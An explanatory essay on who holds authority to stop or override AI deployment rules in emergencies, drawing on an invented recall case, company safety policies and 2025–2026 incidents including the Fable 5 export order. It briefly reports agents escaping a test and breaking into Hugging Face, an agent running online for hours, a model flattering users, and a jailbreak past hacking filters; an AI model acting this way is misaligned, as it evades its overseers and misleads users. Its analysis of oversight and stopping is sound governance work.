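# Who should hold authority to override normal AI deployment rules during anomalies

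## What does it mean to override deployment rules in an anomaly?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and organisations that use them, follow deployment rules that cover the tests a new version must pass, who approves it, the stages of its release, which safeguards stay on and which uses are prohibited. Most of them work by slowing the process down. An anomaly is an event or signal that the rules do not cover or cannot handle in time. Someone may then have to act faster than the rules allow, and this emergency act is called an override. Many organisations have never settled who may override the rules, for how long, and who checks the override afterwards.

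### A heater recall on a Saturday night

An invented case makes the terms easier to hold on to. A retailer of household appliances answers its customer chats with an AI agent, meaning a system that can take actions as well as write replies. The language model underneath comes from another company. That company is the developer; the retailer, which puts the model to work in its own business, is the deployer. The retailer wrote the agent's instructions, connected it to the order records and gave it a tool that sends out replacement products. (European law speaks of "providers" and "deployers", a looser match than it looks. By the EU AI Act's definitions, which the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, reproduces, a firm that develops an agent and puts it into service under its own name can be a provider too.)

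Every new version of this agent first answers a few thousand old chats, and only testers see the replies. It then takes 2% of live chats for 48 hours, and the old version comes back automatically if complaints rise past a set level. After that, the new version is released country by country. Real releases are similar. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe support agents at the digital bank Nubank, where new versions start at 1–5% of traffic while staff watch satisfaction, error and escalation rates. One of those agents can reissue a customer's card without a human. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant that was tested by replay with no exposure, then in a small live trial called a "canary", and then released by region and language, with the old system on standby.

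At six on a Saturday evening, the maker of a popular fan heater recalls it as a fire risk. The agent's instructions predate the recall, so it still tells customers who report a burning smell to let the heater cool, reset it and plug it back in. If that fails, the agent posts them another heater of the same model. No alarm goes off, because the customers are pleased with the quick replacement. A support worker reading through chats notices the problem at eight.

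The correction is one paragraph of text. Under the rules, it would have to pass the replay and then run in 2% of chats for 48 hours, so until Monday night nearly everyone who asked about the heater would still get the old advice. The rule exists to protect customers from untested changes, but here it would keep giving them dangerous advice that had passed testing.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts a milder anomaly from April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, a model then behind ChatGPT, did well in offline tests and a small live trial, though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that the model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. None of the pre-release tests had measured flattery. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night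 and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not say whether Sunday's change went through the usual tests first.

### Restrictive and permissive overrides

At the retailer, the duty manager wants to switch off the replacement tool before more heaters go out. That would be a restrictive override, an emergency act that stops, withdraws or narrows a system without the usual procedure. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for developers of the most capable models, lists measures ranging from blocking single users or capping the number of requests to taking the model off the market or cutting the power to its servers. The toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap took an intermediate step when it suspended its customer-service agent after the agent confirmed a price rise that existed only as a typo in an email (Mitchell,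 2026, *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*).

The manager also wants every customer to get the corrected instructions tonight, without a replay or a trial. That is a permissive override, an emergency act that allows what the rules forbid, such as skipping a test or lifting a use limit.

The recall requires both switching off the tool and releasing the new text. If the manager only switches off the tool, the agent will keep telling people to plug the heater in. The manager could switch off the whole agent, but then a customer with a smoking heater would join a queue of hundreds for the dozen people on the Saturday shift. If the new text goes out while the tool is still on, a badly worded sentence could leave the agent shipping heaters all night. A company that has authorized someone to stop things may still have nobody authorized to rush out a fix.

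Restrictive overrides can also cause harm, because stopping part of a running system is itself a change that can go wrong. Cloudflare (2025), a company that filters and delivers web traffic, described one such failure in its own network on 5 December 2025. Engineers were gradually rolling out protection against a newly disclosed security flaw, but an internal testing tool could not handle the change. They turned the tool off using a system that reaches every server within seconds. They followed the standard kill-switch procedure, but nobody had ever applied it to that type of rule, and a bug that had been in the code for years brought down about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served for some 25 minutes. The system was not an AI agent and the tool was not causing harm, but any organisation that tests its releases without testing its off switches faces the same risk.

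Neither override brings back the heaters already in the post, so somebody has to ring the customers. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that restoring an old configuration does not reverse what an agent has already done in the world, so agents with consequential tools need procedures for repairing the damage.

Ordinary software management has allowed permissive overrides for years. *Emergency Modifications*, a page from a handbook for US bank examiners, allows shortened request, evaluation and approval steps for urgent changes. It calls for testing beforehand whenever possible and a detailed evaluation as soon as possible afterwards. The Government of British Columbia's *Change Management* guidance assigns approval of emergency changes to a smaller board, usually a subset of the normal one. Engineers also speak of "breaking the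 glass". In Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), this means that certain people can raise their own access rights to deal with a severe incident. In two outages within three weeks, Cloudflare's own security controls had kept staff from the tools they needed for the repair.

### Five powers

"Who can override the rules?" sounds like one question. In the heater case it covers five separate powers:

1. To raise the alarm: to tell someone who can do something about it, in a way that person may not ignore. The support worker does this at eight.
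2. To declare an emergency: to decide that the facts meet the trigger, the condition for using emergency authority.
3. To act: to switch off the tool or release the untested text.
4. To extend the measure beyond the time at which it would otherwise lapse.
5. To review it: to examine afterwards whether the declaration was sound and whether the action fitted it.

Lawyers have long experience of separating these questions. Bjørnskov and Voigt, in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, argue that every constitution with emergency provisions has to settle, at least implicitly, what conditions justify an emergency, who declares it, who ends it, who monitors the legality of the measures, who exercises the powers and what those powers are. In 2017, 81% of the countries with such provisions let the head of state declare an emergency, but 56% of emergency constitutions required somebody other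 than the declarer to approve it, up from 44% in 1950. These figures describe constitutional texts, which a president can ignore. The list applies well enough to companies if we add the power to raise an alarm. Nobody needs constitutional permission to tell a president about a flood, but in a company raising the alarm has to count as a power because a junior worker's warning is so easy to ignore.

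The technical means of stopping a system is separate from the authority to use it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study that runs from escalators to AI agents, treats stopping as an institutional practice. It argues that who may stop a system, what evidence justifies stopping it and whose knowledge counts matter at least as much as the technical means. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 entries from a public database of AI incidents, and they found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 he retained. Among the cases where a stop had been possible, what was missing depended on the harm. With fraud, deepfakes or biased risk scores, someone could usually have intervened in practice, but no one had clear authority to do so. With vehicles and robots, the ability to stop was mostly missing. A language model's judgement about a stop that never happened is weak evidence, but it fits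 the retailer example, where half the staff might know how to turn off the tool and none might be sure they are allowed to.

One person need not hold all five powers, because they have different requirements. The person who first notices trouble often can't weigh the consequences of a shutdown, but can still raise an alarm. Almost everybody can have that power, since a false alarm may take up only ten minutes of a manager's time. Whoever acts on the alarm needs access to the controls. The review needs someone who wasn't involved, because anyone who has just shipped an untested fix has a strong interest in finding that it was the right decision.

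Conflicting interests also interfere before that point. Adobe's head of AI governance wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance* that ethics officers and governance councils can usually flag, recommend and escalate but not stop, and that someone whose main job is shipping products tends to make that decision. In government, the obstacle may be a complicated set of legal, procurement and technical reviews. The attorney Arthur Sidney, in Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, wants agencies to name the person who can halt or narrow a system before they deploy it, and to keep records that let others reconstruct the decision. Both writers are practitioners arguing from experience, without data.

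Splitting the powers to raise an alarm, declare an anomaly and act on it causes delay, because every handover takes time. *Deployment Corrections* offers AI developers the example of a Toyota production line, where any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to pause the line and so holds all three powers. This makes sense where stopping does little harm and the fault is obvious. Even then, giving everyone a power does not ensure that anyone uses it. In February 2026 a man fell and became trapped at the foot of an escalator at a station near Boston, and he died ten days later. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and none of them pressed the marked stop button, which required no permission.

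The retailer could sensibly divide authority by urgency. The duty manager can declare an anomaly and act alone on Saturday night. By Tuesday the urgency has passed, and there is no good reason for the same manager to decide whether the untested text stays in place or whether shipping it was right.

The retailer and the developer each have their own version of all five powers. The retailer can turn off its tool and rewrite its instructions. The developer can withdraw the model, which would end the bad advice but also cut off every other business that relies on it. For systems that the EU classes as high-risk, both have a legal duty to act. The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers with reason to see a risk to suspend use and inform the provider, and its *Article 20* text requires providers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the law's requirements.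 A shop's chat agent would probably fall outside that class, but the retailer and the developer can each still stop it in the same ways.

### Discretion and rule changes

People use the word "override" for many actions that the deployment rules already allow. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives an example from air traffic control in which controllers may immediately override or ignore an AI system's recommendations in their own sector. They set no rule aside when they do, because judging the recommendations is their job. The retailer's automatic return to the old version when complaints climb is also within the rules. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* requires every canary to have an explicit stop condition and an explicit authority to stop, so whoever uses that authority is following the deployment rules. A fair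 test for an override is whether the rules would forbid the same act on an ordinary day.

Written emergency procedures, like the one for banks, are a harder case because the shortcut is itself a rule. It still makes sense to call using one an override, since it sets aside the usual tests and approvals and is allowed only in an emergency. Because the procedure is written in advance, the manager on duty does not have to invent the authority on the spot.

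A permanent rule change is also different. Suppose the retailer decides on Monday that safety recalls will always skip the 48-hour trial. After that, nobody needs to declare an anomaly to skip it, and the decision to change the rule belongs with whoever normally makes the rules. In 2025, OpenAI dealt with the emergency through the Sunday patch, then within days changed the rules for every later model by committing to let behaviour problems such as flattery block a launch.

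A rule can give the wrong result in a particular case and still be worth keeping whole, because people who are free to make exceptions will make too many bad ones. This is why the rules should not simply include the words "unless this seems unwise". Tying exceptions to a trigger and to named people allows some exceptions without allowing them all the time.

### Four comparisons and their limits

Other fields have worked on these problems for much longer. A stock market circuit breaker automatically halts trading when prices fall by a set amount. An incident commander coordinates the response to a fire or similar emergency. A lender of last resort, usually a central bank, grants an exception by lending to banks during a panic when others will not. Clinical escalation lets junior hospital staff, and in some places families, summon urgent help for a patient.

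Each of these institutions deals with something more or less in one place, such as a market, a fire, a bank or a patient, but an AI system can run in many places at once. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can copy and run it, and *Deployment Corrections* concedes that its measures work only while the developer still controls the model. Even if the weights don't leak, control is spread over developers, cloud companies, deployers and users, so stopping an activity at one point may, in Perez's account, leave it running at another. In July 2026 the AI hosting company Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that the intruders were its own agents, which had escaped from a test. Unlike a fire or a falling share price, an AI system may also try to get around the people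 containing it, as these agents did.

A single decision can also affect a very large number of people. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. When a US order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, the company withdrew both models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

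## Who can override the rules inside AI companies today?

Most large AI developers publish a frontier safety policy, which sets out what safeguards each dangerous capability requires and who decides whether a model may go ahead. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

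"Halting" here means only that a company promises not to deploy a model if its dangerous capabilities arrive before the safeguards do. That helps settle who can delay a launch, but not who can withdraw a model that millions of people already use when it starts doing something nobody tested for. The policies contain little on that second question. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, commits the company to validating any reasonable evidence that safeguards aren't working as expected and reviewing whether they are sufficient. This commitment is sensible, but it gives nobody the authority to switch anything off.

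### The named decision-makers

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how it should affect deployment and development. They must then promptly share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the trust must approve the decision in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. The trust can also demand an outside review of the company's risk reports.

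This process is slow, with risk reports coming out every three to six months. If Anthropic finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The policy has no urgent procedure, no deputy for either decision-maker, no time limit on emergency measures and no rule for what happens if the two decision-makers disagree.

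The closest thing to a permissive override in Anthropic's policy is a passage on the safeguards described in each risk report. Anthropic promises either to maintain these safeguards or to track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in the next report. It also promises to try hard to keep lasting changes from adding much risk, but explicitly excludes temporary changes from that commitment. So someone at Anthropic can apparently suspend a safeguard temporarily and report it months later. The policy doesn't define "temporary" or assign this power to anyone.

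In each report, Anthropic must discuss noteworthy deviations, including temporary ones, and revisit any decision since the last report to start using a risky new model internally. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

Anthropic's decision-makers have more discretion than they used to. The earlier policy required the company to stop training if a model reached a certain capability threshold, unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. Whether to pause is now a judgement call, except in a few scenarios that depend on what competitors do.

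At OpenAI, the chief executive decides. Under the second version of the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation, and "OpenAI Leadership" makes the final decision. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), defined Leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. It also let Leadership decide without the advisory group, so that the group could not block a decision by delaying.

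OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is more useful for models already in service. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to show how it complies with Californian and European law. It outlines an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with procedures for judging how severe an incident is and notifying the right internal teams. Response teams investigate and, if necessary, act to contain the incident. This is an urgent procedure, but the public outline leaves out who leads these teams, what they may switch off without asking, and when a measure ends. Review afterward is optional, since OpenAI says it may conduct a retrospective "if needed".

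Who can override the rules is harder to determine at the other four companies. Their entries below come from policies published in 2025. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July 2026), so some details have probably changed since.

Google DeepMind leaves approval to internal governance bodies and Meta leaves it to a leadership team. Microsoft gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. xAI's policy reads most like an emergency plan. xAI says it would notify law enforcement and cut off the accounts involved if it learned of an imminent and seriously harmful event. If leaving a system running would make a catastrophe materially more likely, xAI says it would shut the system down completely until it had a more targeted response. The policy does not identify who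 would order the shutdown.

In the table, "none" means that the published policy has no rule for emergency action on the point.

| Company and date of text | Who decides | Urgent procedure | Deputy | Time limit | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None | None | None | Board and trust promptly after a risk report; deviations in the next report |
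| OpenAI (April 2025 and May 2026) | Chief executive, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Incident response plan, public only in outline | Whoever the chief executive designates (2023 text) | None | Authorities, within legal deadlines |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Internal governance bodies | None | None | None | Aims to inform governments of serious unmitigated risks |
| Meta (February 2025) | Leadership team | None | None | None | None |
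| Microsoft (February 2025) | Executive officers for AI governance | None | Their delegates | None | None |
| xAI (August 2025) | Not named | Account removal and full shutdown | None | "Temporary", without a definition | Law enforcement, immediately |

These companies may be able to respond to an anomaly at night despite the gaps in their policies. Any firm running a service of this size has engineers on call, who presumably have instructions that the public never sees. The law may also require reports that a policy leaves out. But the policies don't make clear whether the engineer on call may withdraw a model without the chief executive's approval. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a proposal for a government-run AI programme, would let technical staff as well as leaders start an emergency pause. None of the six policies clearly gives the company's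 own engineers that power.

### OpenAI's board committee and the lost fast track

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024, that sits above the chief executive. OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update on its voluntary commitments that the committee oversees major model releases and can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Delaware's attorney general agreed to the company's restructuring in October 2025 on conditions that went a little further. They allow the committee to require safeguards, including halting a release, even when the model would pass under OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

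So the committee can block a launch that the chief executive wants. It is less clear whether it can order the withdrawal of a model already in use, because both descriptions are about releases. The 2023 framework let the full board reverse a decision or mandate a different course, which is broad enough to cover a withdrawal. These powers are useful in the days after an emergency begins rather than at its start, because directors don't watch the monitoring dashboards and somebody has to tell them about the problem first.

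The 2023 framework also had a "fast track" for severe risks that developed rapidly. The Preparedness team, which ran the dangerous-capability tests, could ask the Safety Advisory Group to process its report urgently, while the group's chair coordinated any immediate reaction with Leadership. In the framework's worked example, the team discovers a better way of prompting models and forecasts that a model still in training will reach the critical level of hacking ability within six months. Although fast for a committee, this process would have been too slow to help with the heater recall. A more practical provision called for safety drills at least once a year, so that staff could practise responding to a fast-moving emergency.

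It isn't clear whether the fast track still exists. The 2025 framework's sections on testing, safeguards and internal governance don't mention it, and neither does the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI may have kept the procedure in Appendix B of the *Preparedness Framework*, which covers decision-making and which both documents refer to. Even if it did, there is some doubt about who would use it. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

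OpenAI has shown that it can declare a problem quickly. In early August 2026, after a few days of testing an unreleased model called Astra, it concluded overnight that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. It announced this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company paused work on Astra and about two weeks of other training.

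OpenAI's rules were less ready for Astra than its people were. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. It announced the rewrite on 18 August, eleven days after the warning about Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical but still linked to the 2025 version. During those weeks, OpenAI relied on rules it thought were out of date to make decisions about the most dangerous model it had built.

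### How long a stop takes

Authority to stop a model does little good if nobody notices the problem or stopping the model takes too long. Nobody was monitoring the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. In *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, Stan (2026) described an agent that got onto the internet from its training environment and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

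OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a newer, much faster switch, a central system that tracks the models running in the company's research infrastructure and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself breaks down. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice an alert and reach someone authorized to act on it.

Noticing a problem can take much longer than stopping it. According to Constantin, the monitoring that OpenAI now requires for its most capable training runs is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. No one can start deciding what to do until that alert arrives.

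A company could address slow decisions by having a flagged training run stop unless staff cleared the flag within a set time. Someone would then have to take responsibility for continuing an expensive run, instead of needing the courage to halt it. The rule would be harder to apply to a service that other businesses depend on, because a false alarm would interrupt their work too.

### Two anomalies that the safety policies did not cover

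Frontier safety policies cover catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon. Two of the best-known anomalies of 2025 were far less severe, so the arrangements above barely applied to them.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered ChatGPT's users, despite expert testers' unease. A week later, OpenAI wrote that it had had to choose between launching the update and holding it back purely on the testers' impressions, against the measured results. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision. Whoever approved the launch had the power to disregard any alarm the testers raised.

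The correction was faster. On Sunday Sam Altman, the chief executive, said publicly that the model had become too sycophantic and that fixes were coming, and by Tuesday free users had the old version back. OpenAI's account does not identify who ordered Sunday night's change to the model's instructions or the rollback that followed. The people running the product apparently just made the changes, which was fine because everyone, including Altman, agreed that the update had to go. The episode is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if the engineers wanted to pull a model and the chief executive didn't.

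At xAI, people changed a live system without the authority to do so. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction for Grok, the company's chatbot, to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. The company reversed it after users pointed it out.

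At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody altered the instructions of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. The account began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other subjects. The next day, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its code review for changes to Grok's instructions. The company said it would publish the instructions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, add checks to prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

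Both changes were in effect permissive overrides, because they put unreviewed text in front of the public. But nobody had declared an emergency or had the right to skip the review. The February incident had already shown that an employee acting alone could change Grok's instructions, and this was still possible three months later.

The new controls had a mixed record. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler for about 16 hours after an update that xAI traced to old code feeding into the bot. The company did not describe that update as unauthorised, so tighter control over who may edit the instructions might not have prevented it. xAI also did not address urgent corrections in its May statement. If nobody can skip the review, staff who discover overnight that Grok is giving dangerous advice must also wait for a reviewer before correcting it.

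### Customers and bought-in models

In 2023, when the first frontier safety policies were appearing, O'Brien, Ee and Williams tried to fill the gap in planning for problems after launch. *Deployment Corrections* asked developers to keep control over access to their models, set up teams with incident response plans, and agree with customers in advance that the developer may restrict or withdraw a model. It also asked developers, regulators and standards bodies to work out a common approach for the industry.

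Developers have adopted roughly half of the proposal. Companies keep control over access when they run models on their own servers, but give it up when they publish the weights. OpenAI now has the response plan and the teams, and it has the switch for research. Terms of service generally let a developer suspend a customer, but that falls short of preparing the customer to cope with losing the model. Developers have no common approach, as the differences in the table show. It is unclear how much credit the proposal deserves, since new laws and embarrassing incidents were pushing companies in the same direction.

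A deployer can stop using a model without the developer's permission, but it can't keep an old version running once the developer has retired it. The deployer still has to decide who on its own staff can stop the model, such as which employee of the heater retailer may disconnect the agent while it is still earning money.

Every AI system at Adobe has a named owner who can escalate problems to a central steering committee, according to the company's head of AI governance in MIT Sloan Management Review. The committee reports to the trust and security organisation rather than to the product team. The idea is that the people who can block a release should not work for the people who gain from it. This seems right, although the article gives no example of the committee stopping anything.

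Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company could technically comply by writing a name on a form. The Adobe article suggests a harder test, which is whether those people know that stopping the model is their job and have the standing to do it when it disrupts someone else's plans.

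The number of organisations that would pass is unknown. The article claims that most leaders of large companies cannot say who would shut down a harmful model, but this is one insider's impression, unsupported by a survey. A useful survey would ask each company to name the person who can turn a model off, then call that person outside working hours. Asking only whether the company has an AI policy would not be enough, because a company can have a policy, a register of its models and a risk council without authorising anyone to turn a model off.

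## What happened when a US order took two AI models offline in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release, although the company wanted to keep them running. This was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

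Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software security flaws, so Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters to block dangerous hacking requests.

### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of those filters (a "jailbreak") and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*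 (2026).

A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not do so, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff and carried civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it had withdrawn both models from everyone by about 10 p.m.

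Senior engineers flew to Washington that weekend, but the talks stalled. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The list had over 100 organisations, all US companies or federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

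Amazon raised the alarm, while the Commerce Department declared the emergency, acted on it and decided how long the measure would last. The alarm worked very quickly, partly because the person raising it was already on the phone to the White House.

### Two accounts of the trigger

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities. He said officials then asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes posts in which Sacks said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

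Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the technique had found a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that rival models could find them without a jailbreak. Rozenshtein interprets this as a claim that the government knew of the flaws before Fable's release. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

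The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious this jailbreak was. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to them. But Anthropic showed her the report, and officials may have had evidence they did not release. A White House official told Politico that they had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about the findings and felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

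The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. Politico's sources said that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused a fix and had received no details in the first call (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both accounts could be roughly true if Anthropic declined to withdraw a model within 90 minutes over a threat nobody would describe, and officials took that as a refusal to deal with the problem at all.

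### Is using a model remotely an export?

Commerce issued the order through an "is informed" letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this order unprecedented.

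Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two main legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation that allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Export law also has a "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order could therefore cover a Canadian on a work visa in San Francisco.

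Someone who types a question and reads the answer has probably not received any technology. The model's weights never leave the company's servers. The bureau said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law was inadequate.

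Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* predicts that Commerce will respond by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If users can extract the technology this way, access might amount to release. But the same rules don't treat sharing a program's machine-readable code as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests another response, that the model's answers could themselves be controlled technology when they help someone build a cyberweapon. This argument doesn't depend on whether access counts as release, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers.

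Rozenshtein considers the order's legal basis plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock seems closer to the truth about applying the order to ordinary users. Applying it to foreign employees with access to the weights is easier to defend, but Anthropic may have needed some of those people to repair the safeguards. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to strike the order down. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

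### Trigger, scope and notice

Even a lawful emergency order can be badly made. A good one states its trigger, fits the danger, gives some notice, treats similar models alike, faces independent review and sets conditions for ending. The June order did poorly on most of these points, though its defenders have an answer to some of the criticism.

Lutnick named a risk in the letter but didn't give the facts behind it. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report, describes the risk as use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Sacks blamed a jailbreak and Anthropic's refusal to deal with it. Unnamed sources told Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Anthropic says the White House never raised this with the company. In July, Jeffrey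 Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee that the order came from an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not from a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

These explanations call for different responses. A jailbreak needs a patch, and an attack in progress needs a search for the attackers. If the model is too capable to distribute widely, a patch won't help much and the restriction might have to last for years.

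The order's scope did not fit any of them well. Anthropic already barred users in China, so most of the people newly excluded were in allied countries or working legally in the United States. On paper, an American criminal could have kept using Fable, and lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart. Restoring Mythos 5 to a named list fit much better, because the danger depends on who uses the model and what they do with it.

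A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before releasing Fable and heard no objection. Officials say they spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic before issuing the order. This gave Anthropic some notice, but a company can do little with a warning that leaves out the threat. Anthropic's customers had no warning.

The need to act quickly is a reasonable excuse for some of this. If officials believed that hackers were about to use a serious flaw, they could hardly have spent a week consulting first. But urgency doesn't explain why they couldn't describe the flaw to the company when they wanted the company to fix it.

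### Equal treatment and review

Anthropic's rivals kept offering models that could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. An administration official told Axios that those models posed no comparable threat because none exceeded the level set by Mythos, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the government.

Anthropic compared what this jailbreak had unlocked, while the official compared what each model could do if fully jailbroken. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* draws a similar distinction between controlling only new capabilities and controlling any sensitive one. Officials could defend the stricter standard, but they should have announced it before Fable's release.

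Many people suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused contract terms that would have allowed its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the export order further proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Sacks denied any connection. The government also put some pressure on a rival, OpenAI, which limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners on 26 June at the government's request. This weakens the grudge theory a little, although a request is much gentler than an order backed by criminal penalties.

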